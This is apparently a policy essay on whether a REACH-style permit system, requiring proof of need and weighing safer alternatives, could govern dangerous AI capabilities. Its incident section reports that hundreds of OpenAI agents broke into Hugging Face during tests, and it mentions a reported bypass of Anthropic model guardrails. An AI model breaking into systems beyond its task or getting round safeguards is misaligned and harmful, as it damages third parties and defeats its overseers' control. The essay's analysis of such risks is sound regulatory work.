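These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. None of them concerns the model's benefits or whether a safer model could do the same work. The developer must also notify the Commission that it has such a model (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*), but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

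### An acceptable risk by the company's own criteria

Article 55 does not specify how much risk a developer may accept. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a method for deciding this. The Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and they describe the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary way to comply. A developer that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

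A developer that signs the Code must write a safety and security framework that divides systemic risk into tiers and describes the safeguards a model needs at each tier. In it, the developer must explain its criteria for accepting a risk and estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing ones. Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Under Commitment 4 of the Code (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer then decides whether to go ahead with the model.

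Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into poorly protected company networks without human help. Its framework puts this ability in the second of three tiers, which requires filters that block requests for attacks. In tests, the filters stop 99 attempts out of 100. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by a criterion it wrote itself. Another developer with an equally dangerous model might have decided that no more than one attempt in 1,000 could get through, and kept its model off the market. Both could comply with the Code if they could justify their criteria.

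The closest equivalent in REACH is the adequate control route, in which a company shows that exposure stays below a safe level. Like an AI developer, the company may propose its own safe level, but RAC publishes reference values to compare it with, and the Commission decides whether to grant the permit. An AI developer sets the limit, measures the risk and makes the decision itself.

There are good reasons to give developers this much freedom. Nobody has a formula for cyberattack risk comparable to RAC's figure for chromium(VI), and Samwald and colleagues call making these models safe an "evolving challenge". A limit fixed in law could soon be out of date. The freedom also has bounds. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still object to a lax criterion. Developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after release, or sooner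 if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

But the AI Office may have little time to object before a release. A developer can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before putting a model on the market, and then has five working days to give the AI Office access to the framework. That could leave officials about a week to read it, whereas a REACH application can easily take 20 months.

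The Code suggests that, as part of their risk analysis, developers study what other models on the market can do, presumably because a new model adds less danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Developers do not have to consider whether one of those models would serve their customers just as well and more safely.

### What the Commission can do afterwards

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, outside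 evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

By then, several AI systems had attacked other companies during tests. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents. These cases raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. In October, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

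The text of the AI Act supports both sides. Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have trouble enforcing the precautions that might have prevented it.

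On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said the AI Act requires testing by outside experts. Article 55 does not mention them, so the requirement probably depends on the Code, which refers to independent external evaluations.

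Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still gathering information in late November. He also describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as test results and computing power, and to remove models from the market where necessary.

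This concern about self-declaration resembles ChemSec's complaint about applicants who assess their own alternatives. But a REACH applicant that leaves serious doubts about alternatives should not get a permit, whereas an AI developer can keep selling its model until the Commission has a case for restricting it. Virkkunen seems to want a stricter standard. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code allows the company to do so if it concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

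Outsiders also have less to challenge when a developer decides that its own model is safe enough. Sweden could sue over the lead pigments because the Commission had granted a permit, but here a court has no permit to annul. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the Act, and the office may then investigate. Mondaq mentions no similar right for people the model might harm who do not build on it.

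### When the police have to show need

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. Unlike most of the other bans, this one has a procedure for lifting it case by case.

The police may use such a system only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* sets out in full. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

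A police force must apply to a judge or an independent authority for each use. It must show, with objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the use to the time, area and people strictly required. The judge or authority must consider how much harm would follow without the system and how the system would affect everyone's rights. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

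The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a kidnapped child whom the kidnapper plans to move by car. Police may use live biometric identification to find the child, but must define where and for how long. They may not use it to find a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not among the offences for which the Act allows it. The guidelines add that Article 5 does not itself authorise these uses, so police cannot apply for permission unless their member state has passed a law allowing them.

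Article 5's rule on live recognition is close to permit-by-justification, because the police must show need to an independent decision-maker. It does not require a separate analysis of alternatives, but a judge could hardly call live recognition strictly necessary if officers could find a child just as quickly by checking number plates. Weighing the benefits is simpler than in REACH because lawmakers have already decided which purposes can justify the risk, so a judge does not have to put a monetary value on finding a child.

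The rule for urgent cases is also much stricter than the REACH rule on pending applications. Police may start without permission in a justified emergency, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. DCC Maastricht sold lawfully for years while its application was pending, and nobody could reverse those sales.

There is little evidence so far of how well Article 5 works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans a year after they took effect in February 2025. National authorities must report each year how many requests judges received and how they decided them, which should eventually show whether judges ever refuse.

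### Companies that decide who gets access

AI developers have begun to run something like a permit system. In 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to selected users, with a programme called Daybreak to widen access. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models the same year. The open letter to EU leaders names Mythos as the leading example of models with dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

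*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how developers can prevent severe harm, explains the reasoning behind such limits. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor users for attempts at misuse, or restrict the capability to vetted groups and purposes. The paper also recommends using AI to strengthen society's defences. A bank's security team might therefore get access to the capability to find weaknesses in the bank's network before criminals do.

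For the bank, this looks much like applying for a permit. It explains who it is and what it wants to do, and the developer decides. The developer can consider the bank's need and ask whether the public version of the model would be good enough. But Article 55 does not require it to ask, and two developers might treat the same bank differently.

The developer also earns money from the users it accepts, so it has a financial interest in the decision that ECHA's committees do not have. It has reasons to be careful, because an attack by an approved user would damage its reputation and might lead the Commission to intervene. But Article 55 does not give a rejected security team a right of appeal, or give the owners of networks that an approved user might attack a chance to object.

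### Who has to make the case in the United States

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, require large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. Their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own framework, but none of these duties requires the developer to show that anyone needs the model. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As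 AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

Several federal bills would let the government stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three of the four in the table, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the fourth, which Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model |
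|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Block a model's release or use | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A disaster that is foreseeable and close, with damage above $1 billion or over 50 people killed or badly hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shut a system down | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |
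| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development | Congress, through the bill itself | None needed, since the pause lasts until a new federal agency exists |

The first three put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of REACH. A developer may release its model unless the government finds grounds to stop it. Anthropic's draft is the most demanding for the government, because the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

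Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage. The draft covers risk, so the government could act before such damage happened. But it would have to convince a judge that a disaster on that scale was close, probably with evidence largely from the developer or from evaluators the developer pays. To limit this problem, the draft would forbid tying evaluators' pay to the result, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* adds that evaluators who find an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

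The US government has already halted access to models without any of these bills. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its most advanced models because of export controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the suspension from 12 June to 1 July.

None of the four proposals had become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte had introduced in July, and might go ahead without him. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were working on a separate draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

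### Proposals for approval before release

Licensing would put the burden back on developers, who would need approval before releasing a model. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for the most advanced models. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined whether a regulator could approve AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

*Safety Cases* (2024) criticised Anderljung and colleagues for being vague about the evidence a developer would have to provide, and grouped the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would control it, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that people can defer to other AI systems that judge it safe. All four arguments are about risk, so a developer with a convincing one would not have to explain what the model is for.

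*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a treaty, discusses safety cases of this kind but would have the developer show that its model stays below risk limits set by a regulator. Developers could no longer choose their own limits, as they can under the EU Code. The regulator would still need a reliable way to compare a model with the limit. In early work on this, the UK's AI safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have outlined how a developer could argue that its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

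*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes closer to REACH on the burden of proof. It argues that developers should carry the burden because they hold most of the information about the threat, which is also a reason to place the burden on chemical companies. But it would keep every AI product off the market until its possible harms are "fully understood". That standard is stricter than the one in the lead pigment judgments, where the courts accepted negligible uncertainty. Developers keep discovering new abilities in models after release, so requiring full understanding could amount to a ban on new general-purpose models.

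*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes authorising each deployment of a system separately, for a particular place, purpose and set of conditions, which is another similarity to REACH. A hospital might be allowed to use a model to sort patients by urgency while a bank is refused permission to use the same model for loans. Under REACH, Souriau likewise made three separate applications for chromium trioxide. The proposal would produce a digital certificate that regulators, insurers and buyers could check.

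The incidents of 2026 have made licensing more popular with politicians and campaigners. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October article in Common Dreams, calls for licensing and independent testing before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. It mainly argues that insurance and compensation work only for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, and that a company could not pay for a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for acting before release, but it equally supports a licence that depends only on safety.

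None of these proposals is modelled on REACH. They differ on who should bear the burden of proof and who should set the limit, but all centre on whether a model is safe enough to release or use. None appears to require a developer to show that no safer system could do the same job. Someone may have proposed such a permit in less prominent work, but the bills before Congress and the open letter to EU leaders do not include one.

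## Would a test of need and alternatives work for dangerous AI capabilities?

No country appears to have such a permit for AI developers, so there is no direct evidence of how one would work. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), summarised design principles of chemicals laws on testing, registration and sharing costs between companies, and asked whether AI regulation could adopt them. Extending the comparison to permits means reasoning from REACH's record and from attempts in 2026 to control dangerous models.

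### What the permit would cover

The registry number 1333-82-0 identifies chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, so it was clear which substance the European Commission meant when it granted a permit in January 2025 for stripping coatings in the aerospace industry. An AI capability is harder to identify. Testers infer it from what a model does in trials, and the result depends on how hard they try and which tools they give the model.

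Two Anthropic models illustrate the problem. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of the company's most advanced model, Mythos, with extra guardrails for public use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, because Amazon had reported a way around Fable's guardrails. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the bypass had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Fable added little danger if Anthropic was right, but if the government was right, it was Mythos with guardrails that were easy to bypass. Regulators using a list like Annex XIV would have to decide which of them was right before they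 could tell whether Fable needed a permit.

A legislature could list an ability instead of a model and define it by a named test, such as breaking into at least half of a set of practice networks without human help. But a developer that wants to avoid the permit has a reason not to test very hard. The result can also change later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that even harmless fine-tuning (further training on new data) can weaken a model's safeguards. A pigment's carcinogenicity doesn't change, but someone would have to retest a model after every significant change to it.

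The permit could apply to training, possessing or releasing a model, or to using it for a named purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) warned that a licence for release alone may be inadequate, partly because thieves could take a model before its release. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and a further approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The head of a new federal department would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology improves (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

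A permit for training can include safety checks but not a serious test of need, because before training a developer doesn't know exactly what its model will be able to do, let alone which customers will need it. The ability to attack networks might appear halfway through a training run meant to improve programming, and the developer would have a model with that ability before it could have applied for a permit covering it.

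Merely holding a dangerous AI model creates risks. Thieves can copy the model, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, with no customer involved. Asking whether a safer product exists would not have prevented that break-in. Rules on security and containment would address these risks better, and they should bind every company that holds such a model. These rules would be closer to a restriction under REACH than to an authorisation.

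A general release raises the opposite difficulty, because it covers every use at once. DCC Maastricht's application was too broad with six uses, and a chatbot has millions. Need is easiest to judge for a named use by known users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees policymakers already moving in this direction, shifting their focus from the models themselves to who may use them and for what purpose. He worries that this makes AI companies the gatekeepers. If each named use required a permit, a public authority would make those decisions instead.

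### Balancing a benefit against a guess

For a single possible disaster, REACH's condition that the benefits must outweigh the risk becomes:

*B > p × L*

*B* is what society gains from a permit compared with a refusal, *p* is the probability that the permit leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, and *L* is the loss if it does. Suppose a developer wants to give selected defenders a model that can attack networks for a year. The benefit is €50 million, and a disaster would cost €10 billion. The permit breaks even when *p* is 50 million divided by 10 billion, or 1 in 200.

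If experts can say only that the probability is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000:

| Probability of a disaster | Expected loss | Does a benefit of €50 million outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | €100,000 | Yes, 500 times over |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1 million | Yes, 50 times over |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 million | Yes, five times over |
| 1 in 100 | €100 million | No, the loss is twice the benefit |

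The result can be clear even when estimates of the expected loss vary widely. A benefit of €1 billion would outweigh every expected loss in the table, and one of €50,000 would outweigh none. The steel plants' permits resembled the €1 billion case, because even a tenfold error in the cancer estimate would not have changed the outcome. For the AI model, the break-even point lies within the range of estimates, so the result depends on which estimate is used.

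Economists would usually take an average. If every order of magnitude within the range is equally likely, the average probability is about 1 in 700. The expected loss is then about €14 million, and the permit passes. If the authority instead thinks the highest and lowest figures are each 50% likely, the expected loss is just over €50 million, and the permit narrowly fails. No measurement can show which average is right. The loss from a disaster is also uncertain, and if it would be €100 billion, the permit fails on either average.

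The authority would learn the probability of a disaster only slowly from experience. If it were 1 in 100 for each permit, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 permits led to no disaster. The authority could learn more from smaller incidents, such as stolen passwords or customers who try to attack somebody else's network, but it would have to guess how often such an incident turns into a catastrophe. For chromium(VI), RAC could at least use lung cancer figures from two groups of workers.

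REACH's rule on the burden of proof would settle many of these cases. The applicant has to show that the benefits outweigh the risk, so if they don't under a credible estimate, the authority should refuse. This rule is predictable, but its results would depend heavily on which estimates count as credible, since one sufficiently pessimistic expert could block every permit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for accepting risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them. It also notes that companies in safety-critical fields often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce a risk any further. An analysis of alternatives does something similar, with the advantage that the authority can refuse a dangerous tool if a safer one would do the job, without knowing how likely a disaster is.

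### Would something safer do the job?

A company that wants to find the weak points in its own network could use a weaker model, a tool that scans only for known types of flaw, human specialists, or a combination of these. The developer could also run the powerful model itself and send each customer the results, so that no outsider controls it. Limiting access to approved customers is a safety measure, like a mask in a paint shop, rather than an alternative, because those customers still get the dangerous capability.

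In its 2020 note on alternatives, the European Commission compares risks after taking safety measures into account. On that basis, a weaker AI model that anyone can download and modify may be more dangerous than a powerful one whose developer checks every user.

The lead pigment case matters most for deciding how good an alternative has to be. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that any loss of performance is enough to rule out an alternative to a pigment. Under that standard, almost every new AI model would count as necessary, because a developer can nearly always show that its newest model performs best. The authority would instead have to ask what the task requires. If a hospital installs security updates once a month, a method that finds the serious flaws in three weeks may be good enough, even though the strongest model needs two days.

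Network defence differs from paint because advances in the technology can also increase the threat. A bank whose attackers have a stronger model may need a stronger one itself, whereas a better pigment doesn't worsen the weather that a bridge's paint must withstand. This is probably the best argument for giving defenders a dangerous capability. It still needs evidence of what attackers can do now, because otherwise any developer could justify any model by citing a hypothetical attacker.

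Some AI companies also argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a Microsoft framework for considering how much a model adds to what existing tools can do, because this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on other companies' tolerance of risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable.

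There is some logic to this, since *p* counts only the added probability of a disaster. But a rival's model also reduces the new model's benefit. If the rival's is just as capable, defenders can use it instead, so the new model adds little benefit or risk. REACH doesn't allow this argument. RAC estimates the cancers among people exposed through the applicant's own use, and it doesn't lower the estimate if workers at another company breathe the same kind of dust. A competitor's product matters only if it is safer, and then it counts against the applicant.

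Small additions to risk can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators need a stable limit on total risk before they compare a new model with existing ones. If ten successive models each raise the probability of a disaster by a fifth, the probability ends up more than six times as high, although no single developer raised it much. An authority that issues all the permits could track the total. It could also account for improvements in defences, which the same report mentions as reducing the risk. This is a reason to give defenders access.

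### Decisions in weeks, and models that nobody can recall

DCC Maastricht waited almost 34 months for the decision on its pigments, but the alternatives to an AI model can change within days. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners while Anthropic's two models were off the market. An authority that followed REACH's timetable would take 20 months to decide whether customers needed a model, and by then they would probably no longer want it.

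Governments can act much faster than that. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was removing access. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed access for a list of organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. But officials were dealing with one company, in intense daily talks, and the order gave no specific details of their concern. A permit authority would need to be nearly as fast while handling many applications and explaining its decisions.

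REACH's rule on pending applications should be reversed for new AI capabilities, so that no access is allowed before a decision. Otherwise the applicant gains from every delay, as DCC Maastricht did. Under the reversed rule, though, a slow authority could keep a useful tool off the market without ever justifying a refusal. A legislature could set a short deadline for decisions and let the applicant ask a court to enforce it.

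After a pigment is banned, companies stop using it, but the paint already on bridges stays there. An AI model is easier to withdraw than a chemical if the developer runs it on its own computers, because the developer can end all access within hours. But customers keep whatever they have already learned from the model, including any list of flaws in other people's networks.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it works. Tse and colleagues call releasing a model this way "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. The developer also cannot see who uses the model, and fixes reach only users who choose to install them. Reddie likewise writes that nobody can practically contain published weights.

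A permit for named uses makes no sense for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can use them for anything, indefinitely. The developer would have to apply for all uses together. Under the General Court's reasoning on broad applications, doubts about some uses would weaken the case for the rest, so an honest application could hardly succeed. In practice, requiring developers to justify uses before getting a permit would ban open release of any model with a listed capability.

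Restricting open-weight models would have drawbacks. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights let defenders inspect and adapt a model, run it on their own machines, and depend less on a few large providers. They add that modifying and running the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced attackers. Still, they want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious thresholds before release, because few controls remain afterwards. Permits limited to a short list of dangerous capabilities would leave most open models unaffected.

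### Who holds the evidence?

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approving advanced AI models in stages, and says that approval suits industries where companies know far more than the authority does. That is true of AI, but outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims more easily than a chemical company's. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment would have to send people to hundreds of workshops to measure the air, whereas a government laboratory with access to a hosted model can test the same model that customers use.

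Such tests are useful but cannot rule out every weakness. Before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. None found a method that worked very broadly, but Amazon later reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic says perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer today, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop all new releases.

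The Commission made a similar argument about the lead pigments when it said that some uncertainty always remains, and the answer here is similar. The possibility that someone will one day find a bypass shouldn't block every permit, but if a particular bypass already works, the developer should have to show what an attacker could and couldn't do with it. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this in June. Developers can present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the methods for building one as "nascent" and questions whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

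Customers have most of the evidence of need. The developer knows what its model can do but not why a particular water company couldn't manage with a weaker one, just as DCC Maastricht couldn't describe every customer's product. Each customer could send its justification directly to the authority, which would also keep details of the customer's network from the developer.

Judges could check whether the authority had examined the alternatives, answered contrary evidence and reached a conclusion, which is largely how the General Court reviewed the pigment permit. They could not determine whether the probability of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The authority would have to give them written reasons. Where the evidence would help attackers, it could publish a summary and show the rest only to the court. The judges would also have to rule faster than the General Court did on the lead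 pigments, because that case took more than 27 months and a one-year AI permit would have expired long before the judgment.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into computer networks without human help. The developer wants to offer it for 12 months to 200 vetted organisations so that they can find flaws in their own networks. The rules and figures are invented.

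The law lists any system that can break into at least 10 of 20 practice networks. The authority tests the model, which gets into 14, so the developer needs a permit. The developer's first draft describes the use as "cybersecurity", which could include almost anything. The authority makes the developer change this to "finding flaws in networks that the user owns". It also names all 200 organisations in an annex and publishes enough about the use for makers of other tools to respond.

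The risk comes from misuse by an employee or the theft of login details. The developer estimates that each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a leak during the year, or 0.2 expected leaks across the 200 organisations. Experts put the chance that a leak causes a €10 billion disaster before anyone stops it at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20. Multiplying by 0.2 gives a probability of disaster between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and so an expected loss between €100,000 and €100 million. The claimed benefit of €50 million falls within that range, so, as in the earlier table, the estimates don't settle whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

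The authority then looks at alternatives. It decides that an ordinary company needs to find at least 80 of 100 flaws planted in a test network within 30 days. Operators of power grids, water supplies and hospitals have only five days, because attackers have exploited new flaws in their systems within a week. A trial gives these results:

| Option | Flaws found out of 100 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
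| The model in the application | 92 | 2 days |
| Scanner for known types of flaw | 45 | 1 day |
| Weaker public model | 61 | 2 days |
| Weaker public model with human specialists | 84 | 3 weeks |

For 150 of the organisations, the weaker model with specialists meets the requirement, although it finds fewer flaws than the dangerous model and takes longer. There are enough specialists for all 150, so the authority refuses these organisations access to the dangerous model. If some of them had been unable to hire specialists straight away, the authority could have considered temporary access with a substitution plan, as REACH allows.

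The other 50 run critical systems and cannot wait three weeks. The authority asks whether the developer could run the model for them, but they show that national law forbids giving an outside company that much access to their networks, so no suitable alternative remains.

The smaller group also changes how the benefit compares with the expected loss. These 50 organisations account for €30 million of the benefit, because the other 150 would mainly have saved on specialists' fees. With a quarter as many users, the expected loss falls to between €25,000 and €25 million. The benefit now exceeds even the highest estimate, so the authority can grant the permit without agreeing on a probability. This assumes that a disaster would cost €10 billion. At €100 billion, the highest estimate would be €250 million, which again exceeds the benefit.

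The authority decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons. The developer has to keep the model on its own computers, record every session, report suspected misuse within a day, and cut off any user when the authority asks. One of the refused companies, a bank, goes to court and argues that 30 days is too long for its network. The court has a month to rule. If it annuls the permit, all access stops until there is a new decision, so an annulment cannot free the developer from the permit's limits the way it freed DCC Maastricht.

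The AI permit ends after 12 months unless the authority has approved a new application, whereas the chromium trioxide permit of January 2025 runs until February 2035. At renewal, the authority repeats the trial with the tools available then, and the 50 operators may lose access if a safer tool now performs as well as the permitted one.

The US government did something partly similar in June 2026 when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex to a letter, according to Semafor. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions would get access, but that it was unclear which ones. The published parts of the letter refer to "appropriate safeguards" and do not mention whether a weaker model would have been enough.

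### The case for a permit

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a disaster was foreseeable and close. With estimates of its probability ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the department might well fail, and the model would stay on the market. Under permit-by-justification, the model would be kept off the market because of the same uncertainty.

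There are good reasons to make the developer prove its case and to refuse the permit if doubt remains. The developer can produce more evidence than anyone else, and it earns money from taking the risk. A wrong refusal usually means losing the benefit of one use for a limited time, while a wrong approval could cause damage that no developer could pay for. The argument is weaker for defensive tools, since refusing one could itself allow a disaster if attackers already have the same capability.

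Permits for named uses are also more selective than a ban. In June, the first order against Anthropic cut off both hospitals and criminals. In the invented case, 50 operators keep the tool they need and 150 companies use something safer. The developer must prove its case again when the permit expires, and by then people will know more about the model and its competitors.

Published reasons would answer part of the industry's criticism. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he doesn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". A permit authority would pick customers too, but by known criteria, and a rejected customer could go to court. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is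 "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it has not endorsed a test of need, and Gold reports that OpenAI does not want government control of access to become the long-term default.

### The case against

Delay is the most obvious objection. REACH decisions take years, and attackers keep working while an AI authority studies alternatives. A 60-day deadline helps only if the authority has enough experts to meet it, and AI companies are competing for the same people. The best remedy is to require permits for only a few capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes licences as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules seem inadequate. For emergencies, the law could copy the EU's rule on live facial recognition, which lets police start at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours.

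Permits could also protect the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests and may find it easier to get their customers through vetting. Sharing costs and test results, as chemical companies do under REACH, would help smaller developers, and so would having the authority run and pay for the tests. The analysis of alternatives could also help them. Under today's rules, a small company with a narrow, safe scanner can only try to outsell a larger rival. With permits, it could also give evidence that customers don't need the rival's model, just as makers of lead-free paint could give evidence against the lead pigments.

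The objection that the test relies on guesswork is harder to answer. The alternatives largely decided the invented case, and the balance was clear only because the group of users had become so small. Where nothing safer exists and the possible disaster is enormous, the authority would still be guessing at a probability and presenting the result as an assessment. Under REACH, applicants supply most of the figures and tend to overstate the benefits, and officials hesitate to refuse. The same could happen with AI permits. An authority could reduce the temptation to rely on such guesses by admitting in its decision that it cannot estimate the risk, and giving that as its reason for refusing or limiting access.

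The most serious objection is that dangerous uses may move abroad. REACH has this problem with goods painted or plated in other countries, but the cancer risk to workers then leaves the EU with the factory. Moving AI misuse abroad would not remove the risk to the EU, because an attack on a European power grid can come from anywhere. If a developer outside the EU publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers will download it without applying for a permit, while defenders who obey the law wait for a decision.

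In that situation, the authority should treat the foreign model as evidence of what defenders face, which would make their need easier to prove. It should not approve every domestic release on that basis, because each new model may still be slightly more capable, easier to use or harder to trace than the last. A country with leading developers can reduce the danger considerably by controlling what they release. A country without any can decide only which tools its own defenders may use, and a strict test of need could do more harm than good there.
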